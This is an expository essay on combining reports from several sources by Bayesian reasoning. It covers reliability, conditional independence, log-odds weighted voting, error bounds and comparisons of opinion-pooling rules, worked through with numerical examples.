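# Source reliability and source independence in Bayesian aggregation

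## How reports from several sources combine

Bayesian aggregation combines the reports of several sources on one question into a single probability. The arithmetic is the same whether the sources are witnesses, experts, thermometers or climate models. How much a listener should learn from them depends on their reliability, which is how often their reports are true, and their independence, which is roughly whether each source adds something the others have not. Probability theory gives a number for how far a second witness should change a listener's belief, which rules of thumb such as courts' hearsay rules and scientists' preference for varied evidence do not.

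*The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) starts with an everyday example. Someone wonders whether there will be a thunderstorm tomorrow, and Alex, a trustworthy friend who is not a meteorologist, thinks there will be. When a second friend, Jessie, also predicts a storm, intuitively the listener should be more confident. How much more depends on how good the two friends are at predicting storms, and on whether they reached their views separately or both heard the same forecast on the radio. These are separate questions. If both friends accurately repeat one excellent forecast, their reports together provide only as much evidence as that forecast. Friends who know nothing about weather provide no evidence, even if they have never met.

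### Odds and likelihood ratios

The calculation is easiest in odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4 to 1, and a probability of one half to odds of 1 to 1, or evens. The listener begins with prior odds, the odds before any report comes in. Bayes' rule then gives the odds afterwards:

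posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Evidence multiplies the odds of the claim by this ratio, a rule that Turing (2015) called the factor principle in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a wartime manuscript on codebreaking published decades later. He illustrated it with made-up mortality figures. One man in five dies of heart failure, and two in three of those men die in their beds, compared with one in four of the men who die of other causes. Learning that a man died in bed therefore multiplies the odds of heart failure by (2/3)/(1/4), or 8/3. The odds rise from 1:4 to 2:3, and the probability doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. Heart failure is still less likely than other causes because its initial probability was so low.

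A report from a friend, Alex, is the same kind of evidence. Let r be Alex's reliability, the probability that a yes-or-no report from Alex is true, and suppose that r is the same whether or not a storm is coming. Alex then predicts a storm with probability r if one is coming and 1 − r if not. So a "yes" from Alex has a likelihood ratio of r/(1 − r), and a "no" has a ratio of (1 − r)/r.

If r = 0.8, Alex's prediction multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so a listener who began at even odds now has odds of 4 to 1. If Jessie is equally reliable, independent of Alex, and makes the same prediction, the odds are multiplied by 4 again, to 16 to 1, a probability of about 0.94. If Jessie had predicted a calm day instead, the two reports would have cancelled out, returning the listener to even odds.

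The combined probability also depends on the prior. Where storms come one day in ten, the same two reports raise the odds of a storm from 1 to 9 up to 4 to 9 and then 16 to 9, or probabilities of 0.31 and 0.64. Alex is right four times in five, but most of the storms Alex predicts don't happen because calm days are so much more common. In a hundred days, Alex correctly predicts eight of the ten storms and raises eighteen false alarms on the ninety calm days, so only eight of the twenty-six storm predictions, or 0.31, are correct.

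Turing worked in logarithms because they turn long products into sums, which are easier to handle. A source of reliability r adds the logarithm of r/(1 − r) to the log-odds of whatever it asserts. This amount is the source's log-odds weight, and a theorem about weighted majorities shows that it is also the best weight to give the source's vote. The wartime unit was the deciban, and a weight in decibans is ten times the base-10 logarithm of r/(1 − r). Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's statistical work in World War II*, traced the underlying idea to the philosopher Charles Peirce, who called it weight of evidence in 1878. Good, who had been Turing's main statistical assistant, thought that a deciban or half a deciban was about the smallest change in evidence that human intuition can register directly.

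A report at r = 0.8 has a weight of six decibans. For comparison, Turing went on to suppose that the dead man's father also died of heart failure and that the man slept on the ground floor. With the invented frequencies for these, the three facts add 4.3, 3.8 and 10 decibans, and the low prior subtracts 6. The total of 12.1 decibans corresponds to odds of about 16 to 1, the same odds that the two friends' reports give a listener who started at evens.

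### The scale from 0 to 1

Reliability runs from 0 to 1, but the worthless sources are in the middle of the scale and not at the bottom.

| Reliability r | One "yes" multiplies the odds by | Weight in decibans | Odds after two independent "yes" reports, from evens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no finite number | unlimited | certainty that the claim is true |
| 0.95 | 19 | +12.8 | 361 to 1 |
| 0.8 | 4 | +6.0 | 16 to 1 |
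| 0.6 | 1.5 | +1.8 | 9 to 4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 to 1 |
| 0.2 | 1/4 | −6.0 | 1 to 16 |
| 0 | 0 | unlimited, against the claim | certainty that the claim is false |

A source with r = 0.5 is a randomiser, and its reports multiply the odds by 1, leaving them unchanged. A source with r below 0.5 is anti-reliable. It is wrong more often than right, so its "yes" is evidence for "no". The scale is symmetrical about its midpoint, so a "yes" at r = 0.2 has exactly the same force as a "no" at r = 0.8. At r = 0 the source is always wrong, and a listener who knows this can reverse every report and learn as much as from a source with r = 1.

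A listener needs to know how reliable a source is to update correctly on its report. One who starts at even odds and mistakes a source with r = 0.2 for one with r = 0.8 will move to 4 to 1 in favour of a claim when the report supports 4 to 1 against, which is worse than learning nothing.

### Independence given the truth

Multiplying 4 by 4 is legitimate only if the two reports are conditionally independent. This means that once the truth of the claim is fixed, one source's report tells nothing more about the other's. Write S for the storm, and A and J for Alex's and Jessie's predictions of it. Then the condition is

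P(J | A and S) = P(J | S), and P(J | A and not S) = P(J | not S).

The independence assumption covers both the case where the hypothesis is true and the case where it is false, because the likelihood ratio divides the probability of the reports in the first case by their probability in the second. Turing likewise assumed that the facts about a dead man were independent if the man had died of heart failure, and also if he had not.

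Conditionally independent reports will still be correlated overall if the sources are better than chance. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, explain why with two competent jurors. One juror's "guilty" opinion makes it more probable that the defendant is guilty, which makes it more probable that the other juror thinks so too. The same happens with the two friends. If the probability of a storm is 0.5 and r = 0.8, Jessie has a 0.5 chance of predicting a storm. Once Alex has predicted one, Jessie's chance rises to 0.68, which is 0.8 × 0.8 for the case where Alex is right plus 0.2 × 0.2 for the case where Alex is wrong. The friends agree on 68 days in a hundred without speaking to each other, compared with 50 for two people tossing coins. But if the listener already knows that a storm is coming, Jessie's chance of predicting it is 0.8 whatever Alex said.

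This definition bears on an old dispute about whether agreement can make up for weak witnesses. C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that agreeing witnesses can make a story highly probable even if each is weak, so long as each has some credibility to begin with. Laurence BonJour replied in 1985 that independent witnesses need no initial credibility. Erik Olsson later proved Lewis right if "independent" means conditionally independent, in an argument that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* reproduces. The proof is very short in odds form. A report that is worthless alone has a likelihood ratio of 1, and multiplying any number of these ratios still gives 1, so even a thousand agreeing randomisers leave the prior unchanged. Michael Huemer, who published the first argument of this kind against BonJour, now thinks that it was a mistake, partly because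 he no longer accepts conditional independence as the right reading of "independent". His objection to that reading doesn't affect the result for reports that are conditionally independent.

### Drawing the assumptions

A Bayesian network is a diagram that shows which things depend directly on which. Each uncertain matter is a node, and an arrow runs from one node to another that depends on it. Each node has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. Pilditch and colleagues use the textbook example of a wet lawn. "Sprinkler" and "rain" each send an arrow to "wet lawn", so the lawn's table has to cover four cases. No arrow joins the sprinkler to the rain, because the sprinkler runs on a timer. Leaving out an arrow is also an assumption. Here it means that, until someone looks at the lawn, learning that it rained doesn't change the probability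 that the sprinkler was on. After someone has found the lawn wet, learning that it rained lowers that probability.

The diagram for Alex and Jessie has one node for the storm and an arrow from it to each friend's report. There is no arrow between the reports because they are conditionally independent given the truth about the storm. If both friends listened to the radio, the diagram also needs a node for the forecast, with an arrow from the storm to the forecast and arrows from the forecast to the two reports. The reports are then no longer independent given the truth about the storm, since a mistaken forecast would mislead both friends. Copying and shared background require other arrows and nodes.

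Leaving arrows out also greatly reduces the number of probabilities a listener needs. A claim and twenty sources can combine in 2²¹ ways, about two million, and a listener who assumed nothing about independence would need a probability for each. With arrows only from the claim to the reports, the listener needs just the prior and twenty reliabilities. However, nothing in the diagram tests whether the other arrows should have been left out. Suppose the radio forecast has r = 0.8 and both friends simply repeat it. The right odds are 4 to 1, but a listener who leaves out the forecast node gets 16 to 1. Treating reports that share an origin as if each were new evidence is called double counting.

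Researchers often measure the accuracy of such beliefs with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Brier (1950), *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the score for rain forecasts, in a version that adds the errors for "rain" and "no rain" and so runs from 0 to 2. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* gives the single-outcome version, which runs from 0 to 1. In that version, a listener who always says 0.5 scores 0.25. A listener who hears only Alex can expect 0.16, and one who hears two independent friends can expect about 0.12. The double counter can expect 0.18, which is worse than if they had ignored Jessie.

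### Yes-or-no claims and equal error rates

The calculation about the two friends relies on two idealisations, which most models of this kind share. The first is that the question has a yes-or-no answer, so any two sources who are both wrong must agree. When there are many possible answers, two wrong sources seldom agree, so agreement is much stronger evidence. Suppose a question has a hundred equally likely answers, and a witness gives the right one a tenth of the time and otherwise picks a wrong one at random. The odds are 9 to 1 against a single witness's answer being true, but 11 to 9 in favour if two independent witnesses give the same answer. Lewis had cases like this in mind when he wrote of unreliable witnesses who tell the same story.

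The second idealisation is that a source errs equally often in both directions. Medical tests usually do not, so they have two figures: sensitivity, the share of sick patients who test positive, and specificity, the share of healthy patients who test negative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives the likelihood ratio of a positive result as sensitivity/(1 − specificity). The review *RT-qPCR Testing and Performance Metrics in the COVID-19 Era* gives the ratio for a negative result as (1 − sensitivity)/specificity. If both figures equal r, the first formula is r/(1 − r) again and the second is its inverse. If they differ, "yes" and "no" carry different weights. For example, if a friend predicts 90% of storms but also predicts one on 40% of calm days, a "yes" from the friend multiplies the odds of a storm by 2.25, while a "no" divides them by 6.

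When sources have different false positive and false negative rates, whether one is right is also correlated with whether another is right, even if their reports are conditionally independent. In the courtroom example from the handbook chapter *Jury theorems*, guilt is easier to identify than innocence, so if one juror is right, the defendant is more likely to be guilty and the other jurors are more likely to be right. If the chance of a storm is 50%, two friends with the error rates just given are each right 75% of the time, but when one is right, the other is right 78% of the time. This correlation also disappears once we condition on whether there is a storm.

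A good record doesn't guarantee that a source is informative. Where storms come one day in ten, someone who says "calm" every day is right 90% of the time, but listeners learn nothing from it. Conversely, a source that misses most storms can be informative. Suppose a friend predicts only 30% of storms but raises a false alarm on just 5% of calm days. A storm warning from this friend multiplies the odds of a storm by 6. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, majorities of independent voters grow more accurate as they grow larger, but the theorem's state-conditional form requires each voter to be right more often than not in each state separately, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out. These friends fail that condition on stormy days, so a large crowd of them would vote "calm" before nearly every storm. A listener using Bayes' rule would notice that the share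 predicting a storm was nearer 30% than 5%, and expect the storm.

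## Weights when each source's reliability is known

If a listener knows how reliable each source is, and the sources are independent, there is a provably best way to combine their reports. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, considered groups whose members share a goal but differ in how well they can tell which of two actions will achieve it, such as a firm run by the heads of its production, marketing and personnel departments. If the two actions are equally likely beforehand to be right, the most accurate rule is a weighted vote in which a member with reliability r gets the weight log(r/(1 − r)). Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, present the same theorem, which Shapley had proved in 1979, and note that researchers on pattern recognition and automata already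 knew the mathematics. Berend and Kontorovich (2015), in *A Finite Sample Analysis of the Naive Bayes Classifier*, trace it to Neyman and Pearson's 1933 work on hypothesis testing.

### Why these weights are best

Suppose the listener has to answer "yes" or "no" after hearing the reports. For any given pattern of reports, the chance of answering correctly is just the probability of the chosen answer given that pattern, so the listener can't do better than to choose the more probable answer every time. With even prior odds, the reports' likelihood ratios multiply to give the odds of "yes", so their logarithms add:

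log-odds of "yes" = total weight of the sources saying "yes" − total weight of the sources saying "no".

The result is positive exactly when the "yes" side has more weight. The weighted vote therefore picks the more probable answer for every pattern of reports, and no other rule can be right more often.

Berend and Kontorovich's version of the argument also gives the error rate. Suppose two sources with r = 0.8 say "yes" and one with r = 0.9 says "no". Either the first two are right and the third is wrong, which has probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.064, or the reverse, which has probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.036. The listener cannot tell from the votes alone which has happened, so the best strategy is to bet on the more probable case, which is wrong whenever the other case holds. The rule's overall chance of error is the sum of the smaller probabilities from every such pair.

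A source's weight depends only on its own reliability because, under conditional independence, its report contributes the same likelihood ratio regardless of the other reports. Shapley and Grofman call this result "quite counterintuitive", since a voter's influence on the outcome does depend on the other voters. In a group with reliabilities 0.55, 0.6 and 0.7, the weights are 0.9, 1.8 and 3.7 decibans, so the most reliable voter outweighs the other two together and decides every vote. If the least reliable voter improves to 0.65, that voter's weight rises to 2.7 decibans and the other two weights stay the same. Any two voters now outweigh the third, so the best rule is a simple majority.

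Weak sources can still improve a decision when combined with stronger ones. Shapley and Grofman's other example has two members with r = 0.9 and three with r = 0.6. Following one of the best members gives the right answer 90% of the time, and a simple majority of all five does worse, at 87.7%. The optimal rule reaches 92.7%. Under that rule, the two best members decide when they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't.

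Many other sets of weights would produce the same decisions in this group, because the decisions depend only on which coalitions can outvote which others. With five voters, there are only seven essentially different weighted majority rules (Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei 2025, *Who Reviews The Reviewers?*). But only the log-odds weights, up to a common scaling factor, are right for every group the source might join. Log-odds weights are also the only ones that give the listener a probability as well as a verdict.

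If the prior odds are uneven, the listener adds their logarithm to the total and does not change the sources' weights. If storms occur on one day in ten, for example, the prior has the same effect as one more source with r = 0.9 that has said "no".

### Randomisers and anti-reliable sources

The theorem does not require sources to be better than chance. A randomiser's vote gets a weight of zero, and an anti-reliable source's vote gets a negative weight, so it counts in reverse. Abramowitz and colleagues describe the case of two sources, one better than chance and one worse. If their reliabilities are 0.7 and 0.2, the best rule is to do the opposite of whatever the second source recommends, which is right 80% of the time. They call such a source an "anti-dictator". (Correlated errors can also give a negative weight to a source that is right more often than not, but that is a separate effect.)

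Five sources with reliabilities 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2 show how far the weighted vote can depart from a head count.

| Reliability | Report | Weight in decibans | Effect on the log-odds of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | no | +9.54 | −9.54 |
| 0.7 | yes | +3.68 | +3.68 |
| 0.6 | yes | +1.76 | +1.76 |
| 0.6 | no | +1.76 | −1.76 |
| 0.2 | yes | −6.02 | −6.02 |
| Total | 3 to 2 for yes | | −11.88 |

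Most of the sources say "yes", but the odds of "yes" are 7/3 × 3/2 × 1/4 × 1/9 × 2/3 = 7/108, a probability of about 6%. The two sources with r = 0.6 cancel each other out. One of the other two "yes" votes comes from a source that is wrong four times in five, so it strengthens the case for "no".

It is less clear how often negative weights are useful in practice. Abramowitz and colleagues give the example of a remote sensor that has drifted so far from its calibration that its readings are dependably wrong, as has happened on spacecraft. They would like to believe that jurors and peer reviewers are never so reliably wrong. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights*, ignore every source with r below 0.5, because a malicious source that knows the listener will reverse its reports can mislead them by telling the truth. This is a good reason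 not to reverse the reports of an opponent who can adapt, but it doesn't apply to a broken sensor or to a person who is sincerely and consistently mistaken.

### How accurate the best rule is

Berend and Kontorovich asked how often the optimal rule goes wrong, and found that the answer depends mainly on a quantity they call the committee potential:

Φ = the sum over all sources of (r − 1/2) × log(r/(1 − r)), in natural logarithms.

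On average, the reports move the log-odds towards the truth by twice the potential Φ. A source of reliability r moves them towards the truth by its weight with probability r and away from it by the same amount with probability 1 − r, so its average contribution is (2r − 1) times its weight. The chance of error is at most e^(−Φ/2) and at least 3/(4[1 + e^(2Φ + 4√Φ)]), so it falls towards zero as sources join if, and only if, Φ grows without limit.

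Anti-reliable sources, those with r below one half, add to the potential because r − 1/2 and the logarithm are both negative, which makes their product positive. A source with r = 0.2 contributes as much as one with r = 0.8. In the group of five, the source with r = 0.9 contributes the most (0.88), followed by the usually wrong source with r = 0.2 (0.42), the source with r = 0.7 (0.17), and the two with r = 0.6 (0.04 each). A source contributes nothing only if it answers at random (r = 1/2). Under a simple majority vote, by contrast, a large crowd of independent anti-reliable sources is almost certain to reach the wrong answer.

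The potential is more informative about large groups than small ones. For the five sources, Φ is about 1.55, which puts the chance of error between 0.02% and 46%. Adding up the pairs gives the true figure, 8.8%. Berend and Kontorovich show that the upper limit is close to the truth for large groups of barely competent sources, and the lower limit is close for a single nearly perfect source. They conclude that the potential is too coarse a measure to close the gap between the limits.

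*Sharp bounds on aggregate expert error* (Kontorovich and Avital, 2024) extends a tighter pair of limits from later work. With even priors and equal error rates, the chance of error is at most half the product of 2√(r(1 − r)) over all the sources. A randomiser leaves this limit unchanged, while a source with r = 0.8 or r = 0.2 multiplies it by 0.8. For the five sources, the upper limit is 21% and the matching lower limit is 5%.

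Their upper limit also covers sources that err more often in one direction than the other. For these sources, the limit uses balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, in place of r. The forecaster who says "calm" every day has a balanced accuracy of 0.5, the same as a coin's. The balanced accuracy of the friend who misses most storms but rarely raises a false alarm is 0.625.

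### Averaging probabilities and multiplying odds

The most familiar way to combine opinions is to average them, which is called linear pooling. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, use the example of three climate experts who give probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 to a temperature rise of more than one degree in twenty years. With equal weights, the pooled probability is 0.5. If the panel thinks one expert is more competent, it can give that expert more weight, but the weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1.

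The weights in linear pooling look like the log-odds weights but behave differently. A probability of 0.8 from an anti-reliable source is evidence against the claim, but any positive weight on that source pulls the average towards 0.8. Linear pooling can at most ignore the source by giving it a weight of zero. Negative weights would not solve this, because the result might not be a probability. For example, weights of 1.5 and −0.5 on opinions of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.3.

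An average also has to lie between the lowest and highest of its inputs. Suppose the listener first translates each of the five reports into the probability it would justify alone. The source with r = 0.9 said "no", which gives 0.1, and the others give 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. This translation corrects for the anti-reliable source, but the average of the five probabilities is 0.4. The correct answer, 0.06, is below all five, so no average with non-negative weights can equal it.

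Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, propose a multiplicative rule instead, which they call Upco. Two people who give a claim the probabilities p and q should both move to

pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

Upco multiplies one person's odds by the other's, so two opinions of 0.8 combine to 0.94, just as two independent reports at r = 0.8 do from an even prior. Easwaran and colleagues call it "synergy" when agreement makes people more confident than any of them was alone. In one of their examples, two people judge the sex of a chick by eye and cannot explain how they do it. One is 70% sure that the chick is male and the other is 90% sure. Linear pooling with equal weights gives 80%, so the more confident judge becomes less confident after meeting someone who agrees. Upco gives 95%. If the two are responding to different features of the chick, an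 increase is clearly right, because the 90% judge has gained more evidence that the chick is male.

### The case for linear pooling

The best-known defence of linear pooling is a theorem. Dietrich and List report that Aczél and Wagner in 1980 and McConway in 1981 proved that only linear pooling meets two requirements. The first is that the group's probability for each event may depend only on the members' probabilities for that event. The second is that the group must adopt the members' opinions when they are all identical. *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one* extends the result to groups that, for example, have views on rain and on interest rates but no interest in the probability of "rain or an interest-rate rise".

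Under the event-by-event requirement, a committee can settle one question at a time, and a chair cannot change the group's view on snow by adding hail to the agenda. The requirement also fits a democratic idea of what a group opinion is. Easwaran and colleagues grant that averaging is also easy to compute, though so is their own rule.

Both requirements are questionable if the aim is accuracy. The rule about identical opinions forbids synergy, so two friends who are each 80% sure must stay at 80% even if each has separate evidence. The event-by-event requirement is odd for compound events, since the group's view on "snow or wind" ought to reflect what members think about snow and about wind. It also prevents the group from trusting a member more on some subjects than on others. If the weights vary from event to event, the resulting probabilities may not add up. The original theorem also needs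 more than two possible states of the world, so it does not single out linear pooling for an isolated yes-or-no question.

Another problem with averaging is that the result depends on the order when people do it in sequence. Someone who starts at 0.5 and averages equally with a person at 0.9 and then with one at 0.1 ends at 0.4, while the opposite order gives 0.6. Pooling all three opinions at once avoids this, but people who repeatedly average with their neighbours cannot. Averaging can also create correlations that nobody believes exist. Suppose one adviser gives rain and a train delay a 90% chance each, another gives them 10% each, and both think the two events are independent. The average gives each event a probability of 0.5 but gives both together 0.41, whereas independence would require 0.25. The multiplicative rule gives 0.25 here. Dietrich and List think this objection is weaker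 than it looks, because non-dictatorial multiplicative rules fail to preserve independence in some other cases, and because a group need not preserve accidental independence.

Dietrich and List conclude that linear pooling has a procedural justification, as a fair representation of what the members think, but not an epistemic one. That seems right about how a listener should learn from sources, but it does not make multiplication correct in general, since multiplying suits people with separate evidence and not friends who heard the same forecast. For people with shared information, they favour geometric pooling, which averages the logarithms of the probabilities and so, like linear pooling, leaves a unanimous opinion unchanged.

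A shared prior causes a similar problem. Suppose storms come one day in ten, and two friends each have an independent indication of a storm with r = 0.8. Each arrives at a probability of 0.31, or odds of 4 to 9. Upco multiplies these odds and gives 16 to 81, a probability of about 0.16, but the correct figure is 0.64. Upco has counted the low base rate twice, and dividing the product by the prior odds once corrects this. Easwaran and colleagues offer modified rules for shared background knowledge, and present Upco only as a shortcut for people who cannot carry out the full Bayesian calculation. According to *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024), the rule adds the other person's evidence to one's own, at least for opinions about objective chances. It is reasonable to use Upco where it does this.

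### What wrong weights cost

The optimality theorem assumes that the listener knows each r exactly. Small errors usually do little harm, because changing the weights affects decisions only when it changes which coalitions win. Bai and colleagues describe accuracy as a staircase that stays level for a while and then drops as the listener's estimate moves away from the truth. If the true values are close to a drop, even a small error can reduce accuracy.

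Larger errors in the estimated reliabilities can reduce accuracy considerably. In one of Bai and colleagues' examples, the true reliabilities are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9, so the best rule is to follow the third source, which is right 90% of the time. A listener who thinks they are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.8 will use a simple majority, which is right 79% of the time. Their simulations suggest that overestimating a source tends to reduce accuracy more than underestimating it. They suspect this is because an overrated source sways many votes, while an underrated one matters only in close votes.

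Mistakes about the sign of a weight are usually the worst. Here is what happens to the five sources from the worked example under various treatments:

| Treatment of the five sources | Share of answers that are right |
|---|---|
| Correct weights | 91.2% |
| Source with r = 0.9 mistaken for 0.8 | 90.2% |
| Source with r = 0.2 ignored | 90.0% |
| Source with r = 0.2 mistaken for 0.8 | 77.4% |
| Simple majority | 70.7% |

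Ignoring the anti-reliable source lowers the listener's accuracy by about one percentage point, while trusting it lowers accuracy by fourteen. A listener who trusts it is also overconfident, expecting to be right 91% of the time but actually being right 77.4% of the time. With the reports in the example, trusting the source changes the odds for "yes" from 7:108 to 28:27, just enough to reverse the verdict. The example also supports the strategic objection to negative weights. If the source with r = 0.2 noticed that the listener was reversing its reports and began telling the truth four times in five, the listener's accuracy would also fall to 77.4%.

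Abramowitz and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by modelling a fallible judge who weights each expert by how often the two would agree. When the experts' reliabilities are 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, a judge who is right only 60% of the time gives the best expert a weight of about 0.32 in natural logarithms, instead of the ideal 2.2. The group is still right 89.8% of the time, compared with 90% under ideal weights and 82% under a simple majority. The judge's weights are all too close to zero, but their signs and order are correct. A judge who is right 40% of the time would produce the same weights with every sign reversed, and the group would be right about 10% of the time. In simulations where experts ranged from almost always wrong to almost always right, accuracy was high once the judge was better than chance, and improved little as the judge became more reliable.

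An error in a source's estimated reliability changes its weight most when the reliability is near 0 or 1. Mistaking a source with r = 0.6 for one with r = 0.65 changes its weight by less than one deciban, whereas mistaking 0.94 for 0.99 adds eight, because the listener has underestimated the source's error rate by a factor of six. In *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, the 2014 conference version of their paper, Berend and Kontorovich show how such errors weaken their guarantee. If each of n weights is within ε of its correct value, the upper bound on the chance of error rises from e^(−Φ/2) to e^(−(2Φ − εn)²/(8Φ)), provided εn is less than 2Φ. This bound covers the worst case, in which all the mistakes favour the wrong answer.

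Errors in the estimated reliabilities matter less if they average out. Bai and colleagues prove that if the listener's estimates are correct on average, and the sources' true reliabilities vary independently around them, then the listener will be right exactly as often as they expect to be. With the weights fixed, accuracy changes linearly with each source's true reliability, so sources that turn out better than expected make up for those that turn out worse. Knowing the exact reliabilities would still help, but only by a limited amount. With four sources whose estimated reliabilities are 0.8, 0.75, 0.7 and 0.6, each within 0.05 of the truth, the listener can expect to be right 84.5% of the time. By Bai and colleagues' formula, learning the exact reliabilities would add at most five percentage points. If a source estimated at 0.8 might really be at 0.2, the uncertainty is much larger, and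 the listener needs a probability distribution over r instead of a single number.

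## Averaging over reliable and anti-reliable sources

A listener who does not know how reliable a source is can spread their probability over several values of r. This distribution is the listener's trust in the source, and its mean is their expected trust. Suppose the listener meets a stranger from a population where 60% of people have r = 0.8 and 40% have r = 0.2, and cannot tell which kind the stranger is. People who are wrong four times in five may be rare, but instruments can easily fail this way. If the maker of a water-testing strip prints the colour key backwards, a strip that would have been right 80% of the time will be wrong 80% of the time.

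### One report from a stranger

If the claim is true, a reliable stranger will say "yes" with probability 0.8 and an anti-reliable one with probability 0.2. The listener gives these two types probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, so the overall probability of hearing "yes" is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. If the claim is false, it is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44. The likelihood ratio is 0.56/0.44, or about 1.27, the same as for a source known to have r = 0.56.

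The same holds for any distribution of the source's reliability, r. If the listener's mean for r is m, the probability of a "yes" is m if the claim is true and 1 − m if it is false. A single report therefore has a likelihood ratio of m/(1 − m), the same as a report from a source known to have reliability m. The spread around the mean makes no difference to a single report. For example, a report from a stranger who has a 56% chance of being always right and a 44% chance of being always wrong also has a likelihood ratio of 1.27. The rule assumes that the source's reliability is independent of whether the claim is true, which fails for claims such as "most people round here are liars".

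The listener should average the true-positive and false-positive rates over the possible sources before calculating a probability. Averaging the likelihood ratios instead would give 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1/4 = 2.5, which is far too high. Averaging the final probabilities can also give a slightly wrong answer. Bovens and Hartmann do this in *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* for a listener who knows only that a source is better than a randomiser. They treat every combination of true-positive and false-positive rates as equally likely, as long as the true-positive rate is higher. For one report on an even-odds claim, their method gives a probability of 0.69. Averaging the two rates first gives 2/3 and 1/3, and so a probability of 0.67. This is the correct figure, because hearing "yes" makes it more likely that the source is one that says "yes" too readily.

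### Ten strangers, or one stranger ten times

If the listener draws ten strangers independently, so that one stranger's reliability gives no information about another's, each "yes" multiplies the odds by 1.27. Ten of them raise even odds to about 11 to 1. A formula of Laplace's gives the same answer for ten unanimous witnesses with r = 0.56. Haenni and Hartmann (2005) explain in *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources* that unanimous witnesses must either all be right or all be wrong, so the odds are r¹⁰ to (1 − r)¹⁰. Six agreeing strangers are slightly stronger evidence than one friend known to have r = 0.8.

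Ten reports from one stranger are much weaker evidence, even if the stranger investigates afresh each time. Ten "yes" reports are likely if the claim is true and the stranger is reliable, but just as likely if the claim is false and the stranger is anti-reliable. The listener cannot use the reports to tell these two cases apart and is left with the prior odds that the stranger is reliable, 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1.

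| Unanimous "yes" reports | Odds if each comes from a separately drawn stranger | Odds if all come from one stranger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.27 | 1.27 |
| 2 | 1.62 | 1.43 |
| 3 | 2.06 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 11.2 | just under 1.5 |
| no end of them | no limit | 1.5 |

If the stranger's reports are mixed, only the margin counts. When "yes" reports outnumber "no" reports by d, the likelihood ratio is

(1.5 × 4^d + 1) / (1.5 + 4^d),

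which approaches 1.5 as d grows and 2/3 as it falls. If the prior odds are uneven, the ceiling applies to the factor by which the reports can multiply them. Where storms come one day in ten, this stranger can never raise the probability of one above 1 in 7.

Ten different sources face the same ceiling if they are all reliable or all anti-reliable together. Ten strips from one maker share a colour key, so if the key is backwards, all ten are anti-reliable, and the calculation is the same as for one stranger reporting ten times. Strips from ten different makers are like ten independently drawn strangers. Results from strips that share a key are independent given both the truth and the state of the key, but not given the truth alone. If the water is contaminated, the chance that a second strip detects it rises from 0.56 to 0.71 once the first strip has detected it, because a correct result makes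 it more likely that the key is right.

A majority of strips from one maker is therefore right about 60% of the time, however many strips there are. This is an instance of a jury theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy for voters who share evidence and circumstances that are sometimes misleading. As the group grows, its accuracy approaches the chance that the shared circumstances favour the truth, plus half the chance that they favour neither answer.

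The ceiling exists only because the source might be anti-reliable. If the other 40% of strangers were randomisers, ten unanimous reports from one stranger would raise the odds to about 166 to 1, and further reports would raise them without limit. A long run of agreement would then make it likely that the stranger is reliable, because a randomiser seldom says "yes" ten times in a row. But agreement can't distinguish a reliable source from an anti-reliable one, because both are equally consistent. Checking the stranger on questions with known answers would remove the ceiling by showing which kind the stranger is.

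### Trust spread over the whole scale

Listeners seldom have only two values of r in mind. Let f be the listener's trust density, a curve whose height at each r shows how much probability lies near that value. Suppose one source gives a very large number n of reports on one question, and a share q of them say "yes". If the claim is true, the probability of these reports at a given r is

r^(nq) × (1 − r)^(n(1−q)).

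For large n, this has a sharp peak at r = q, since the source must be right in a share q of its reports. If the claim is false, the corresponding peak is at r = 1 − q. The two peaks have the same height and width, so averaging over the listener's trust leaves only the density at each peak, and a listener who began at evens ends with odds of

f(q) / f(1 − q).

The prior f(r) = 2r gives an expected trust of 2/3. If the source says "yes" in 80% of its reports, the odds tend to 1.6/0.4, or 4 to 1, as the number of reports grows. The listener becomes almost certain that r is either 0.8 or 0.2, and considers 0.8 four times as likely.

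With this density, the odds after k "yes" reports and j "no" reports from one source are exactly (k + 1)/(j + 1). Eight against two gives 3 to 1, and eighty against twenty gives 3.9 to 1. Ten unanimous reports give 11 to 1, compared with 1,024 to 1 for ten independently drawn strangers. The odds from unanimous reports can grow without limit because f(0) = 0, which means the listener gives a negligible chance to sources that are always wrong. If the source errs at a steady rate, however, the odds eventually level off.

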